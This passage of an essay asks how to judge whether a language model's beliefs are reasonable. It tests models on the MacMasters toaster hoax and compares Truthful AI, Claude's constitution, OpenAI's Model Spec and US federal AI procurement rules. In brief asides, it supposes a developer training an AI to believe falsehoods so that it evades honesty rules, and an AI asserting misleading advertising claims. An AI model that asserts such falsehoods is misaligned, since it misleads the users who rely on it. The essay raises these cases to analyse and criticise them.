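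| Set the standard | Have a panel read those pages and give a range of credences | An open corpus |
| Add evidence | Put a report of the exposure in the prompt, then try an irrelevant passage and a bare denial instead | Any model |
| Remove evidence | Train a copy of the model without the pages on MacMasters | An open corpus and enough computing power |
| Repeat | Do the same for other hoaxes and for real but obscure inventors | The same as above |

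Suppose the corpus ends in 2021, the search finds only pages that repeat the hoax, and the panel's range is 0.80 to 0.95. A model with a credence of 0.85 passes so far. The testers then show it a news report of the exposure, which they judge to be 100 times as likely if MacMasters is an invention as if he is real. The odds fall from about 5.7 to 0.057, so the model's credence should drop to about 0.05. A bare denial that is only 1.5 times as likely if he is an invention should lower the credence from 0.85 to about 0.79. If the model responds roughly like this, its false belief is reasonable.

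The same credence of 0.85 would be unreasonable if the search had found the exposure in the corpus. A credence of 0.02 with the 2021 corpus would be accurate but suspicious. As with Piltdown Man, the testers should first look for leaked text, then check whether the model also doubts real inventors who are equally obscure. If it doubts them all, it has just learned to distrust unfamiliar names.

The Pythia models suit a first trial because their public corpus dates from 2020, before the hoax was exposed. But they are small and may not recall MacMasters. If so, testers could put the hoax pages in the prompt of a stronger model, changing the names so that it can't recognize the story. This would show how the model weighs evidence in its prompt, but not whether it weighs evidence the same way during pre-training.

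Outsiders can sometimes show that a commercial model is unreasonable without seeing its corpus. They could ask it for examples of famous Wikipedia hoaxes and, in a separate conversation, ask who invented the toaster. If it describes the MacMasters case correctly in the first conversation but names him as the inventor in the second, it has learned the correction and isn't using it. Showing that a false belief is reasonable is much harder, because testers would have to show that the corpus contained no adequate correction. If the corpus is secret, only the developer can do that.

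### Do the judges' beliefs become the standard?

One objection is that this procedure measures agreement with the panel. A panel of English geologists in 1913 might well have put Piltdown Man at 0.95 and marked down any model that shared David Waterston's doubts. People also have biases. Guan cites an international study in which people rated meaningless New Age statements as more credible when they were attributed to a scientist than to a spiritual leader, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. The models mostly rated the spiritual leader as more credible. Because the statements were meaningless, matching the human preference would not have made a model more reasonable.

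Popular support for a standard doesn't answer the objection either. Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American users of language models, and most agreed with the paper's principles, including that a model should change its beliefs more in response to more reliable sources. This is some evidence that the principles aren't eccentric, but people who agree that reliable sources deserve more weight can still disagree about which sources are reliable.

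The objection has less force against some of the tests. If someone could make a sure profit by betting against a model's probabilities, the model is incoherent no matter who judges it. A model that ignores its own rating of a source fails by its own standards. Forecasts are scored against what actually happens, and testers can also use them to check the judges. Suppose a panel reads files on hundreds of questions that have not yet been resolved. If about 80% of the claims it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out to be true, testers have some reason to trust the panel on questions that will never be resolved.

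Tests of accuracy depend on judges too. ConflictScore examined 50 cases in which its tool disagreed with the reference answers and found that 28 of the reference answers were wrong or out of date. Testing reasonableness requires more judgment, but the judges can show more of their reasoning. A panel that scores the MacMasters belief at 0.8 can publish its estimates of how common made-up biographies are and how likely a real inventor would be to leave no trace before 2012. Someone who disagrees with either estimate can change it and recalculate the score.

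Panels of judges will still start from different assumptions. One panel might think that 1 in 20 Wikipedia biographies of this kind is false and another that 1 in 200 is, so they would reach different credences from the same pages. Testers should publish both panels' results. A model whose credence falls between them may be reasonable, but the choice of judges isn't enough to explain a credence far outside both ranges.

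## Who decides the standard a model's beliefs should meet?

Two careful panels can judge the same belief differently, so it matters who chooses the panel and what instructions it follows. Currently, the companies that build models mostly set their own standards, and the US government sets conditions for the models it buys. Some standards require statements to be true, some require confidence to fit the evidence, and some require little more than careful wording.

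A case from 2020 helps to compare them. On 28 March, the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as fact on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. In July, 239 scientists backed an open letter arguing that it could spread through the air indoors, and the WHO later accepted this. Suppose an ideal reader's credence in the WHO's claim would have been 0.7 in March 2020, 0.3 after the letter and close to 0 by 2022. These rough figures are enough to show how a model that flatly repeated the claim would fare.

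### Falsehoods a model should have recognized

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed a detailed standard. They call a system honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful if it rarely asserts anything false. They would rather require truthfulness, partly because enforcing it doesn't require finding out what the system believes. Also, a company that profits from a falsehood could get around an honesty rule by training its system to believe the falsehood.

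*Truthful AI* proposes penalizing only negligent falsehoods, because no system can avoid every falsehood. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system should have been able to recognize this. Evaluators would first estimate how likely the statement is to be true, using everything known at the time of the evaluation, including discoveries made since the statement. They would then ask whether AI systems of the time could have known better with the information available then. They wouldn't judge by the particular system's abilities, because a company could then escape blame by releasing a weak system.

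In one version of the test, the evaluators and a set of benchmark AI systems each score a statement from 0 to 1, and the statement is negligent only if both scores fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. Evaluators today might give the WHO's claim 0.02. Benchmark systems given only the evidence available in March 2020 might give it 0.7, so repeating it then would not have been negligent. Given the evidence available in 2022, they would score it near 0, and repeating it would be negligent. But Evans and colleagues add that even a probably true statement can be unacceptable if it is worded with far more confidence than it deserves, so calling the claim a fact in March 2020 might still have been unacceptable.

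This is close to a standard of reasonableness but more lenient in some ways. A model that invents a botanist's birthday and happens to be right has not stated a falsehood, so it passes. The standard also compares a model with other AI systems instead of an ideal reader. The three models in Thelwall's study missed more than 80% of the retractions he tested. If the benchmark systems had the same weakness, a model that repeated a retracted finding would not count as negligent. Evans and colleagues would raise the standard as AI improves, which should help.

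Evans and colleagues' standard is stricter about a developer's choice of evidence. They imagine a company whose AI system sells hats and claims that the hats block almost all UV light, when they block only one type. If the company had trained the system only on its own advertising, the claim might fit the system's evidence perfectly. Evans and colleagues would still hold the company responsible because it should have given the system better information, whereas a rule based only on whether the belief was reasonable would not.

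### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. Its standard of honesty is that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes. It also calls for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". This second standard is one of reasonableness, because it concerns how confident Claude should be and not just whether it reports its confidence accurately.

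By this standard, Claude should not have stated the WHO's claim flatly in March 2020, even given the WHO's authority. Claude should have said that the WHO was probably right, and by August that it was probably wrong. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and they count deliberately vague answers as a failure of honesty.

It is hard to know when a reason to disagree with an official body is good enough. Suppose the body is right about 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A model disagrees with it on ten of them, correcting four of its five errors but making six new ones, so the model is right about only 93. A model that is good at spotting official mistakes can still do worse than one that always defers, because official mistakes are rare. The constitution's standard allows for this, since an official position is itself evidence, but a model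 could easily give that evidence too little weight.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026. One of that version's five core values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model could meet that requirement while being sincerely but unreasonably sure of the WHO's claim.

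It would still have made the kind of mistake OpenAI wants to prevent. In the previous version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asked models to try to avoid factual and reasoning errors and to express uncertainty, in order to limit harm. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

The Model Spec also ranks its rules. In the early 2025 version, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, "Do not lie" was a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline. Mowshowitz explains that users can explicitly override a user-level rule, while a guideline is a weak default that can be overridden without an explicit instruction. A user who wanted a one-line answer might therefore have received the WHO's claim without the doubts.

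### What the US government asks of the models it buys

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) is an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, explained how to apply them that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gives their wording:

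- **Truth-seeking.** Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. They must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

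The first principle leaves open what "truthful" means. A model that repeated the WHO's claim in March 2020 broke the rule if "truthful" means saying only what is true, even if it had good evidence, but it may have complied if the word means being honest. The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty is closer to reasonableness, but it applies to what a model says, not what it believes.

OMB's guidance relies mainly on documents and complaints, and includes no procedure for settling what is true. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, summary information about the model, resources for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies can also ask for more, such as scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance in May on including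 the principles in its contracts. OMB's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

| Standard | Main demand | Model flatly repeats the WHO's claim in March 2020 | Model with current evidence repeats it in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Truth, with an exception for errors that AI systems of the time couldn't recognize | Not negligent, unless the wording was too confident | Negligent |
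| Claude's constitution | Honesty and reasonableness | Too confident | Unreasonable |
| Model Spec | Honesty about what the model knows, and an effort to avoid errors | Dishonest only if the model hid its doubts | An error, and dishonest if the model knew better |
| Executive order and OMB | Truth or honesty, and acknowledging uncertainty | Depends on what "truthful" means | A violation, unless "truthful" means only honest |

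### Should a model that millions of people use meet a stricter standard?

One argument for a stricter standard is that all of a model's users share its errors. If three independent advisers each have a 5% chance of answering a yes-or-no question wrongly, a majority of them will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But someone who asks the same model three times may get the same mistake each time, and a friend who uses that model won't notice it either.

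Evans and colleagues add that the usual restraints on human falsehoods work less well on AI. Many laws against lying require an intention to deceive, and concern for reputation may not restrain a model. High standards could also cost less to enforce for AI, because developers can test a system before release and record its outputs.

The philosopher of science Richard Rudner made a more general argument in 1953. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis conclusively, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is called inductive risk.

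In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research, such as deciding whether an unclear slide of a rat's liver shows a tumour. Developers make similar choices when they decide how strictly to filter text about vaccines. Douglas thinks values help determine how much evidence is enough, but she doesn't think they can replace it.

Rudner's point leads to a threshold like the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. If a true answer does b units of good and a false one does h units of harm, a model should answer without a warning only if

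credence > h / (b + h)

If the benefit b is 1 and the harm h is 19, the threshold is 0.95. With a million users, the benefit and the harm are both a million times greater, so the threshold is still 0.95. Having more users raises the threshold only if harm grows faster than benefit. For example, if a shared mistake does three times as much harm per person because nobody is left to catch it, the threshold rises to 57/58, or about 0.98.

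The more users a model has, the stronger the case for checking its claims carefully. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being wrong about a claim, and the error would cost each user a dollar. A $1,000 check that halves this chance saves a single user 2.5 cents on average, but it saves a million users $25,000. So a developer should investigate claims that no individual would bother to check.

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath go further than Rudner. In a 2002 paper they imagine a traveller who hears from a stranger that a train stops at Foxboro. The stranger's word is enough if the traveller is just curious, but if the traveller's career depends on getting to Foxboro, the traveller should ask someone else. Fantl and McGrath conclude that two people with the same evidence can differ in whether they are justified in believing something, because more is at stake for one of them. On this view,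 which philosophers call pragmatic encroachment, a model that gives medical advice to millions might be unjustified in a belief that a private individual could reasonably hold.

Evidentialists such as Feldman and Conee reject this, because they think justification depends only on evidence. They can say that the traveller has the same reason to believe the stranger in both cases, but more reason to check in the second. Learning that a mistake would be serious gives the traveller no evidence about where the train stops.

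Evidentialism seems right about credences. Suppose a model's evidence supports a credence of 0.95 that a drug dose is correct, but the model lowers its credence to 0.8 whenever a nurse asks. About 95% of the claims it holds at 0.8 in those conversations would then be true, so it would be badly calibrated. When either mistake could do harm, it is also unclear whether caution means raising or lowering a credence. Wrongly denying that a virus is airborne leaves people unprotected, while wrongly asserting it may lead them to use up scarce masks. Fantl and McGrath can accept this, since their argument is about when someone may treat a claim as settled.

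Even then, it is unclear whose stakes should count. The same model may discuss a dose with a nurse and with a student preparing for a quiz. If the highest stakes among all its users counted, the model would be justified in believing very little. If only the current user's stakes counted, it would gain and lose beliefs between conversations without learning anything. It is simpler for the model to have the same credence in both conversations and warn the nurse.

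Richard Jeffrey gave a similar answer to Rudner in 1956, arguing that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had already replied that someone who reports a probability has accepted a claim about what the probability is. That reply is somewhat persuasive here, because developers must stop checking at some point, and where they stop affects the model's credences. But the stakes then affect how much evidence the model gets, and its credences should still fit the evidence it has.

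Askell and colleagues discuss scale mainly in terms of influence. They warn that because a model talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect, and they want Claude to help people weigh evidence for themselves. This restricts how Claude shares a belief but doesn't require stronger evidence for holding it.

### Questions that divide experts or political parties

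When experts disagree, a standard of truth is hard to apply because nobody can say with authority what the truth is. Evans and colleagues give the example of how minimum wage laws affect unemployment. They suggest treating an overconfident answer as negligent but allowing a suitably tentative one. Being tentative is different from giving a probability, since someone can say very confidently that they have considered all the evidence and God is exactly 72% likely to exist. A tentative claim encourages the listener to look for other evidence.

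Evans and colleagues would even let a system say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it adds that nearly every scientist disagrees. That caveat is enough to meet their standard but not a standard of reasonableness, because the evidence still doesn't support the belief. They acknowledge that their rule could fill answers with caveats, and that a skilled deceiver could still mislead people. They expect users to prefer systems that hedge less, which would give developers a reason to limit caveats.

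Political disagreement is weaker evidence of real uncertainty than disagreement among experts. If economists who have studied the same data disagree, the data probably don't settle the question, and on a permissive view both sides may be reasonable. Members of a political party often get their opinions from the same few sources, so the number of people who share an opinion adds little evidence for it. Evans and colleagues point out that powerful interests can contest a question even when the evidence is clear, as with evolution. A model that gave each side a credence of 0.5 on such a question would be neutral, but it would misjudge the evidence.

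Neutrality is more appropriate for disagreements about values. A model could have a credence of 0.7 that a proposed minimum wage would reduce employment and still take no side on whether higher pay for those who keep their jobs is worth the lost jobs. OMB's two principles are compatible if agencies apply neutrality this way, but they conflict if an agency treats a well-supported factual claim as partisan because one party dislikes it.

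Developers face the same problem. According to OpenAI's summary, an earlier Model Spec included instructions to avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda and to be objective by default. Claude's constitution calls for balanced perspectives where relevant. These instructions don't help much unless someone has already judged which disagreements are about evidence and which are about values.

### Could an authority on truth entrench its own errors?

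Evans and colleagues compare the worst outcome to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Politicians might appoint sympathetic judges, whose rulings would become precedents. The judges might also rely on AI systems that earlier judges had approved, so a mistake could long outlast the people who made it.

Training could make this worse. Suppose an authority wrongly rules that a claim is false, and models stop making it. People who write with the help of those models make it less often too, and the next models train on their writing. Eventually the corpus contains little support for the claim. A model that rejects it is then reasonable by the standard of its evidence, just as a person deceived by Descartes' demon would be, although the authority did not mean to deceive anyone.

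An authority could also punish a model for being right too early. In March 2020, evaluators who trusted the WHO might have given a flat statement that COVID-19 was airborne a score of 0.3 and called it negligent. Evans and colleagues would let models contradict the authority if they say that they are doing so, and regard any ban on such statements as a warning sign. They also want evaluators to rely on evidence instead of precedent, keep reviewing their rulings and, where possible, reverse mistaken penalties. These rules would help if the authority followed them, but a captured authority might not.

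Another safeguard is to have several evaluators, or a decentralized system like Wikipedia, which makes it harder for one group to control every ruling. But if each of five independent evaluators has a 10% chance of being captured, there is a 41% chance that at least one is captured and a 0.9% chance that a majority are. So several evaluators are safer than one if a model needs approval from most of them, but more dangerous if the developer can choose whichever it likes. Decentralized systems also make lasting mistakes, such as the toaster hoax that stayed on Wikipedia for ten years.

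The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, makes a similar objection to the US executive order. It argues that agencies will withhold contracts from companies that don't accept their definitions of truth-seeking and neutrality, and that this will promote censorship and make AI less reliable. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies, which makes it harder to see the government as a neutral judge.

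The order's defenders can answer that a customer is entitled to set conditions for what it buys. According to a passage quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the order covers only federal purchases, and the government should be cautious about regulating how privately sold models work. OMB's guidance also calls mostly for documents and doesn't set up a body to rule on individual claims. These limits reduce the danger but don't remove it, because a developer that sells one model to everyone may change it for everyone to keep a government contract, and vague principles leave officials a lot of discretion over which outputs to complain about.

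Without a public authority, developers would continue to set the standard themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI each write their own standard and train their models to meet it. Competition might push developers to be truthful, but Evans and colleagues doubt that competition is enough, since customers can't detect every falsehood and much of the benefit of trustworthy AI goes to people who didn't pay for it.

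It helps to make whoever judges publish their evidence and the credence they think it supports, as well as a verdict. An authority that wanted to penalize models for saying in March 2020 that COVID-19 was airborne would then have had to publish its reasons for thinking otherwise. The scientists who wrote in July could have shown which of those reasons were wrong.
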